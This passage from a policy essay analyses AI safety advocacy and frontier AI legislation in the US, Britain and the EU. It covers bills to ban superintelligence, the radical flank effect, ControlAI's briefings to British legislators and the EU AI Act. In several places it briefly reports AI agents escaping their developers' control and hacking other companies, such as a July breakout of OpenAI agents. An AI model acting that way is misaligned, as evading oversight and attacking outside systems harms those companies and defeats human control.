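The ban bill cannot have prompted all of these proposals, because some came first. Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 and AI company employees published their letter on July 28, both more than a month before Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Superintelligence had also come up in Congress a month before the Statement on Superintelligence. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to test advanced AI. According to congress.wiki, it called for options to prevent or manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization."

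Industry leaders had also said before the summer's incidents that they might slow down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes several of them. In January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down.

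Some companies' own policies included conditional pauses even earlier. In 2023, about six months after the pause letter, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. That year, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*, defending the "responsible scaling policies" that contain such promises. The demand for a pause probably didn't create these policies, but it was at least part of the debate in which companies defended them.

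Politicians have mostly named incidents as the cause. Sanders's office justified the ban bill by listing cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies. The office says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents took part in the July breakout, more than Mission Local reported, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Common Dreams reported that a milder bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, appeared the same day as Sanders's announcement. Two such different bills more likely appeared together because of the incidents than because one influenced the other.

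The advocates' influence is easier to trace in the more radical bills. In February 2026 Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. In March he proposed a moratorium on new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards, and his office quoted the 2023 letter in announcing it. A Senate bill therefore included a pause three years after the letter called for one, though the bill would halt data center construction instead of AI training.

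Khanna told CNBC that he had based his bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, MIRI and Palisade Research, and not on what AI executives wanted. He said he hoped it would "give voice to the AI safety community." Two years earlier he had signed the letter against SB 1047, a much weaker bill. He may have shifted in response to the incidents, but the nonprofits clearly influenced what he proposed.

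Amodei's and OpenAI's plans show fewer signs of influence. The title of Amodei's essay echoes the employees' letter, which suggests he was responding to people inside the industry more than to Sanders. Khanna's idea of auditors inside every laboratory later appeared in Amodei's outline and the SAFE AI Act, but the same researchers could have been the source for all three.

Companies can also have a commercial reason to want a common limit. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a company that races alone earns 4 and its slower rival earns 1. Whatever the other does, each earns more by racing, so both race and earn 2. If the government fines each company 2 for racing, each does better by slowing down, and both earn 3. Both companies would therefore welcome the fine, even without pressure from activists. This fits Hassabis's and Amodei's statements that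 they would slow down if others did. It also explains why they want an agreement that includes China, since an American fine would not apply to Chinese companies.

The 2023 letter asked for less than a permanent ban and had the support of well-known scientists, but no laboratory paused. In 2026, after models had hacked real companies and begun to speed up AI research, employees and executives made related requests within a few months. The incidents and the technology's progress therefore probably explain most of the timing of these requests. The advocates had more effect on the content of Sanders and Khanna's bills, and perhaps on the options other legislators considered.

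The election is another possible cause. OpenAI announced its proposal four weeks after Democrats won control of Congress, when some regulation had become more likely. This gave the company a reason to suggest rules it could accept before someone else wrote stricter ones. If that was its motive, the threat of a ban would have mattered, along with more realistic threats such as the MONITOR Act. If anyone publishes records of what company lobbyists told congressional offices that autumn, they could show whether the lobbyists cited Sanders's bill as the alternative.

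### When radicals help moderates

A proposed ban on superintelligence could be useful even if it never passes, because it might make required testing look reasonable by comparison. The sociologist Herbert Haines gave an early example of this "radical flank effect" in a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement. He found that outside donations to moderate Black organizations rose sharply in the late 1960s as other activists became more militant, apparently because white donors preferred to strengthen the moderates.

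Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied how radical the other group was in its demands and in its tactics.

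In experiments, radical tactics such as destroying property raised support for the moderate group. The contrast made the moderates look less radical, so participants identified with them more. Radical demands did not have this effect. People who want to ban superintelligence are radical mostly in their demands. They publish letters, meet senators and hold small, peaceful protests. The experiments therefore give little evidence that asking for a ban will by itself make milder rules more popular.

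Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues studied a real protest in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic for several days on the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, equivalent to about 37 people in the sample.

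The researchers could not choose who heard about the protest, so other news that month, such as the United Nations climate summit, may also have affected people's views. They did interview the same people each time, so the results cannot be explained by the second survey reaching more environmentalists. But both studies mainly measured support for organizations, which may not translate into votes in Congress.

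Radical groups can also hurt moderates. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protests reduce support for the movements that use them, partly because observers find it harder to identify with the protesters. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence between 1900 and 2006. They reported in 2015 that campaigns with an armed movement alongside them were generally no more likely to succeed than those without one, and tended to attract fewer participants.

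Whether moderates benefit seems to depend largely on whether the public can tell them apart from radicals. Participants in the 2022 experiments could, because the researchers described each group separately. This is harder in AI politics, because a moderate group may share donors, employees and even former leaders with a radical one, and the industry's allies have good reason to treat them as one movement.

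Two episodes show the risk. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. Stop AI, the group he was reportedly involved with, condemned violence, as did PauseAI, another protest group. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's online forum, which anyone can join. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, but critics could still point to the connection.

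Moderate groups have tried to distance themselves from more radical positions. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public outreach and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted his words. The Alliance for Secure AI distanced itself more gently from the Sanders bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach." A moderate group trying to benefit from a radical one would act this way, but nobody has measured whether doing so helped.

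Legislators may also respond to radicals differently than the public does. A member of Congress who expects a ban has a reason to pass something milder first. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill faced "long odds," so it was not much of a threat in 2026. The local votes against data centers give the industry a stronger reason to bargain, because those bans passed.

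### Should advocates demand what they really want?

AI safety advocates disagree about whether to ask for a ban. MIRI wants advocates to describe the full danger and say plainly that companies must stop. Someone who believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone misleads politicians by asking only for published safety plans, because such a modest request suggests the danger is small. Speaking plainly also lets others with the same worry speak up. Several AI company employees endorsed Sanders's bill, and Cappelletti quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The group ControlAI has taken the same approach with British members of Parliament.

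Supporters of this approach add that moderation won little cooperation from the industry in the fight over SB 1047. If a modest bill provokes the same opposition as a radical one, they argue, advocates lose little by asking for more. But Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 suggests that a modest bill can at least divide the industry.

One reply is that honesty doesn't give politicians a reason to act. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a response to Yudkowsky, points out that marijuana remains illegal under federal law even though most Americans have supported legalizing it since 2013. The essay argues that Congress will treat AI the same way unless members fear losing their seats. It promotes a presidential campaign by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

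One reader objected that if advocates had a hypothetical 10% chance of persuading whoever wins the presidency and only a 1% chance of electing their own candidate, they should concentrate on persuasion. The essay's author replied that the two efforts help each other, because politicians won't be persuaded until they see that voters care. Alex Bores's campaign doesn't settle this central disagreement, since the winner already agreed with him.

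Other advocates prefer modest bills and a good reputation with officials. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argues that the movement has little to offer politicians. Voters approve of safety rules but do not prioritize them, neither party has adopted the cause, and the proposals are too costly to pass quietly. He therefore advises advocates to protect their credibility and avoid "poisoned wins," victories that tie them to unpopular laws or allies. He also advises against another fight like the one over SB 1047.

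Later events contradict part of this advice. SB 53 came from the kind of state campaign that Leicht warned against, and federal legislators later copied parts of it. In a podcast interview published by Qureshi, a representative of Encode, which worked on the California and New York laws, conceded that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily. Encode sees a greater benefit in states building the capacity to regulate. A state office that already receives incident reports can enforce a stricter law sooner than a newly created one. The danger is that legislators will consider the subject finished, especially if AI advances faster than they revisit the law.

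Advocates who work with companies can also be accused of serving them. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Large companies can easily afford to write risk assessments and host evaluators, but a new competitor might not be able to. Mandatory waiting periods could also help today's leaders stay ahead, and the companies that advise on the rules might define danger in ways that mainly affect their rivals.

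The charge deserves to be taken seriously, but it does not fit every part of the plan. Whichever company has a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one, and that company will sometimes be Anthropic. The government could block Anthropic's training too. Laws such as SB 53 also exempt small competitors from most of their duties. Bengio and other academics were asking for a pause long before Amodei proposed one. A company's motives matter less than who sets the standards, who bears the burden, and whether outsiders can enforce the rules against the company that suggested them. Consulting nonprofits instead of executives, as Khanna chose to do, is one way to reduce the risk that companies shape the rules in their own favor.

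A third group of advocates wants an alliance with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join forces with larger constituencies. Protest turnout and polling support his argument. A March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office attracted at most a couple of hundred people, and a poll by the research group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the potential movement a "political juggernaut" and names possible allies from Sanders to Ron DeSantis.

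Leicht replies that in an alliance with many causes, catastrophic risk will be the first demand that negotiators drop. His example is the fight over Trahan's June draft. Leicht writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads against the draft that linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings but did not mention its safety rules. Advocates who cared mainly about catastrophic risk were attacking one of the few members of Congress offering federal rules to address it.

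The outcome was better for the alliance than Leicht's criticism implies. Trahan's November version left stronger state laws in place and still let the government block dangerous models. The Democratic victory may have contributed more to this than the ads did, since Trahan no longer needed as many Republican votes in the House. But so far, the safety side does not seem to have lost its federal rules by rejecting the June draft.

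Concern about automated AI research has spread beyond the advocates who first raised it. In November 2026 the Center for American Progress, an influential Democratic think tank, published *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which urges Congress to act on the danger. Casar presents the issue as part of a fight against the industry's "oligarchs," and in an interview with the progressive outlet MeidasTouch he accused them of trying to eliminate a huge number of jobs, according to Common Dreams. His ban on self-improving AI addresses one of the safety movement's most specific fears. If he introduces it in 2027, the number of Republicans who support it will be early evidence of whether a populist sponsor can win votes for such a measure outside the left.

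## Advocacy and lobbying in Britain and the European Union

An American politician who takes a position on AI may face millions of dollars in attack ads. British and European politicians face nothing comparable, yet Britain still has no law on frontier models and the EU has postponed parts of its AI Act. The EU has also kept binding rules on the developers of the largest models, even though several member governments tried to remove those rules.

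### Limits on election spending

British law caps what groups other than political parties can spend on elections. At the 2024 general election, such a group could spend about £760,000 across the United Kingdom in the year before the vote, and £700 for or against a particular candidate in the last weeks. In the United States, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against one candidate, Alex Bores. Britain also bans political ads on television and radio.

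The US Supreme Court lets Congress limit gifts to candidates but not independent spending. Britain does almost the reverse, limiting spending but setting no general cap on gifts to parties, so a rich donor can still matter. The crypto investor Christopher Harborne gave Reform UK £9 million in 2025. But the party's election spending is capped, and Harborne could not legally have spent £9 million on an ad campaign himself.

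In the EU, laws are proposed by the European Commission, whose officials do not run for office. Members of the European Parliament are elected under rules that vary by country, but no group like Leading the Future took part in the 2024 European elections. Companies in Britain and the EU can still spend as much as they like on lobbying.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, began contacting British legislators in December 2024. It had no connections in Parliament and about three staff for the work. They sent cold emails asking for meetings, explained the risk of human extinction without softening it, and asked each legislator to sign a public statement.

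*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed account. Both belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. An early count was about 20 supporters among some 60 legislators briefed. By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters and had held more than 160 meetings. The latest published figure, in Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026), is "more than 125" at the end of July.

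After a meeting, about 48.5% of the legislators who did not already support the campaign signed. Dividing 125 by 160 would exaggerate how persuasive the meetings were, because some legislators signed without one. The 125 signatories include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 were split almost equally between the House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed.

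The four-sentence statement on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page says that leading scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security," and that Britain should keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems." It does not ask for a ban. Signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, Lord Browne, a former defense secretary.

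One supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, went further in March 2026 and proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, drafted with ControlAI's help. The amendment, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency where an AI system was helping to compromise important networks and posed a catastrophic risk. Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days and report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

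The Commons debated the amendment on June 16 along with many others. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that MPs voted on, and this one is not among them.

Sobel later introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. It would create criminal offenses and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. But it is a private member's bill, meaning an individual legislator proposed it without the government's backing, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

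### What the British government did

Labour's 2024 manifesto had already promised what the signatories were asking for, binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won a large majority, but more than two years later the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, has given AI safety more prominence. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet. But in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), Narayan says he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." He argues that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the power supply and data centers to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model. A technology lawyer told Breese that this overstates the law. Copyright owners can sue over training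 on unlicensed material, but that is different from a ban.

Four days after Breese's article, the government announced narrower measures. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government would consider using the cyber bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that "evade human oversight," and would look at how to report near misses. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) added that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess their own risks.

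On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), a critic, reads it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, a developer anywhere in the world could become a "critical supplier" if a British energy company used its model, and ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose penalties.

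Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces a cabinet committee on AI and a plan for a "Manchester Compact," an agreement among the G20 countries on human control, openness about risks and independent checks. Burnham wants that agreement to come before a British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government hopes to reach the agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 and has set no timetable for an AI bill.

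A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law outright. He told the BBC that Britain risked losing "access to the frontier models" if it legislated. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) adds that officials also fear a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, to lose early access to American systems.

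ControlAI probably deserves some credit for the content of the debate. Sobel had proposed emergency shutdown powers months before OpenAI's agents escaped in July, and members of the House of Lords were calling for similar powers by September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). But the government's amendment, as Telecompaper and Smith describe it, is about investigating and testing AI, not shutting it down.

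The incidents explain the timing of the October measures better than the campaign does. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's September request to Narayan for an update, dealt first with the escaped OpenAI agents. Burnham cited briefings from the AI Security Institute and a recent attack on Britain's welfare department, probably carried out with the help of AI tools. The institute was studying loss of control before ControlAI briefed anyone in Parliament, so the government would probably have taken up the subject in 2026 anyway.

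### Did legislators lack information or persuasion?

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, but Gabriel Alfour designed the plan behind its briefings. Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He says other AI policy groups assume that politicians have heard the case and need persuading, so these groups worry about seeming respectable and stay inside the Overton window. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 British legislators, and 112 supported the campaign.

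Dozens of MPs and peers from several parties signed a statement about extinction, and none seems to have suffered politically for it. This is good evidence that the warning was wrong. More broadly, it weakens the case that advocates should censor themselves instead of asking for what they really want.

The evidence that legislators mainly lacked information is weaker. Those who answered a cold email were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored it, and about half of those who came to a meeting unconvinced still did not sign after hearing the information.

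The government is an even harder case for Alfour. Burnham has spoken with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an institute with more than 100 technical specialists advises him. He describes the danger in much the same terms as ControlAI does. His government still won't legislate because ministers think Britain would lose access to the best models if it did, and more information about extinction would not address that concern.

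*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, takes a position between the two. It agrees that most senior policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, but argues that one conversation changes "almost nothing" and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. The essay cites research on ten-minute doorstep conversations, which shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

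A more basic objection is that politicians risk little by signing. A peer who signs does not face voters, and a member of the Scottish Parliament cannot vote on the Westminster bill that the signatories call for. An MP who signs does not have to defy the party leadership in a vote. Only 11 MPs co-sponsored Sobel's amendment when he proposed it, though about 46 were on ControlAI's list by early May.

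Comparisons with earlier campaigns support the objection. lgonza's analysis rates ControlAI as one of the fastest British campaigns at recruiting legislators, and the numbers support that rating. But recruiting speed is weak evidence of whether a law will follow.

| Campaign | Legislators who backed it | Time taken | Policy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | No frontier AI law |
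| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5½ years | Bill not passed |
| People's Pledge, for a vote on leaving the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Referendum in 2016, with many other causes |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3½ years | Climate Change Act 2008 |

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign also asked MPs for something easy, a signature on a parliamentary motion. It succeeded with signatures from 64% of MPs, after about 200,000 people had written to their representatives. Zero Hour has the support of four times as many MPs as ControlAI but has not secured a law. Signatures seem to have mattered when they represented a majority in Parliament and many voters who cared. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, but its own supporters credit those emails with only five to ten signatures.

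A better test of ControlAI's influence would be a vote on a measure the government opposes. If MPs who had signed rebelled more often than similar colleagues in the same party who had not, that would show that their signatures reflected some commitment.

### The fight over general-purpose models in the EU

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal regulated AI by its use, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. General-purpose models can serve almost any purpose, so they did not fit this design, and legislators spent much of 2023 deciding what to do about them.

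OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that a model like GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. In May 2023 Sam Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. That June, executives of more than 150 companies, including Siemens and Renault, warned in an open letter that the Parliament's version of the act would hurt Europe's competitiveness.

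The most serious challenge came from the French, German and Italian governments. In November 2023, with negotiations nearly over, they proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, without penalties at first. France wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris start-up building its own models, and Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it.

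The three governments lost on the main point. The deal reached that December requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, follow copyright law and summarize their training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models that pose such a risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

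Industry did win some concessions. Open models are exempt from several duties unless they pose a systemic risk, and developers can show compliance by following a code of practice they help write. About two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the case for protecting a European company had also benefited Microsoft.

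The companies had excellent access to officials throughout. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI in 2023 between senior Commission officials and outsiders. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, 84 were with industry (including 10 with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

The British figures are even more lopsided. lgonza's analysis of official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 through the end of 2025 counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers at the department then responsible for AI had 37 meetings with Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, and 28 with everyone outside the industry combined.

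These counts measure access rather than influence. Ministers also meet companies to attract investment, and ControlAI chose to focus on ordinary legislators. In 2023, 87% of those Commission meetings were with industry, yet EU negotiators agreed on binding rules that December, so far greater access did not guarantee the result many companies wanted.

### The code of practice and the delays

The AI Act gives little detail on how a developer should test a model or what level of risk is acceptable. The code of practice covers both. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting from the fall of 2024, and nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that model developers got their own workshops with these experts, while other participants had fewer chances to be heard.

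The Commission published the final code in July 2025, more than two months late. Critics thought successive drafts grew weaker, especially on discrimination and other harms to people's rights. But the final safety chapter requires developers to assess four catastrophic or large-scale risks, including loss of control, and in many cases to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it must still obey the act and show regulators its compliance in another way.

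That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the act for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025.

In November the Commission proposed delaying a different part of the act, the rules on high-risk uses, by up to 16 months. Most of these rules were due in August 2026. In May 2026 the Parliament and national governments agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. They also agreed to ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

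The companies' letter may have contributed to the delay, but other causes made some delay likely even without it. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were behind schedule. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness had made many governments wary of regulation, and the Trump administration was attacking European technology rules.

The agreement left the main duties of frontier developers in place, and the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026, as planned. This does not fit the prediction from the crypto case that industry does best on obscure technical rules, since few voters follow the rules for general-purpose models. Divisions among developers may explain part of the difference. Most of the leading ones had signed the code, while manufacturers, banks and many other businesses wanted relief from the high-risk rules. The ban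 on sexual images fits the prediction better, because voters could easily understand the harm and few companies would defend it in public.

Weak enforcement could still undo much of this. The head of CeSIA fears that even developers that plainly break the act may face no meaningful penalties unless politicians care more about the risks. By keeping regulators cautious, industry would then have quietly gained much of what the three governments failed to get in 2023.

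### How much influence survives without election spending

In Britain and the EU, the AI industry seems to keep most of its influence over the details and timing of policy, because that influence doesn't require a super PAC. Companies get far more meetings than their critics, supply much of the technical knowledge that officials rely on, and help to write the rules.

Developers can also threaten to withhold something governments want. As with the campaign threats that Chamon and Kaplan modeled, a developer may never have to carry out the threat, or even make it, if ministers believe the company might release its models elsewhere. Reynolds gave loss of access as his reason for not legislating, although he named no company that had threatened to leave.

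Evidence from the EU suggests that his fear is exaggerated. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU, compared with the United States. Most models arrived on time. In Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, the figure was 7%, so the act can account for only part of the EU's delays. But the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain, so a company would give up much less by leaving the British market.

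Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing any law. During the June debate on the cyber bill, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah reminded the Commons that the American government had recently withdrawn foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Liam Byrne, another Labour MP, argues that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain.

The strictness of frontier AI rules does not correlate with election spending. Neither the EU nor Britain has AI super PACs, yet only the EU has binding rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed binding rules in the United States, where AI super PACs spent more than $70 million on congressional races in 2026. Market size and dependence on foreign models seem to matter more, but there are too few cases to be sure.

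American campaign money also has some influence in Britain and the EU. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Technology investors, including Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had helped fund his 2024 campaign. European officials deciding how strictly to enforce the AI Act have to consider how the American government will react, even though no American donor can buy ads against them.
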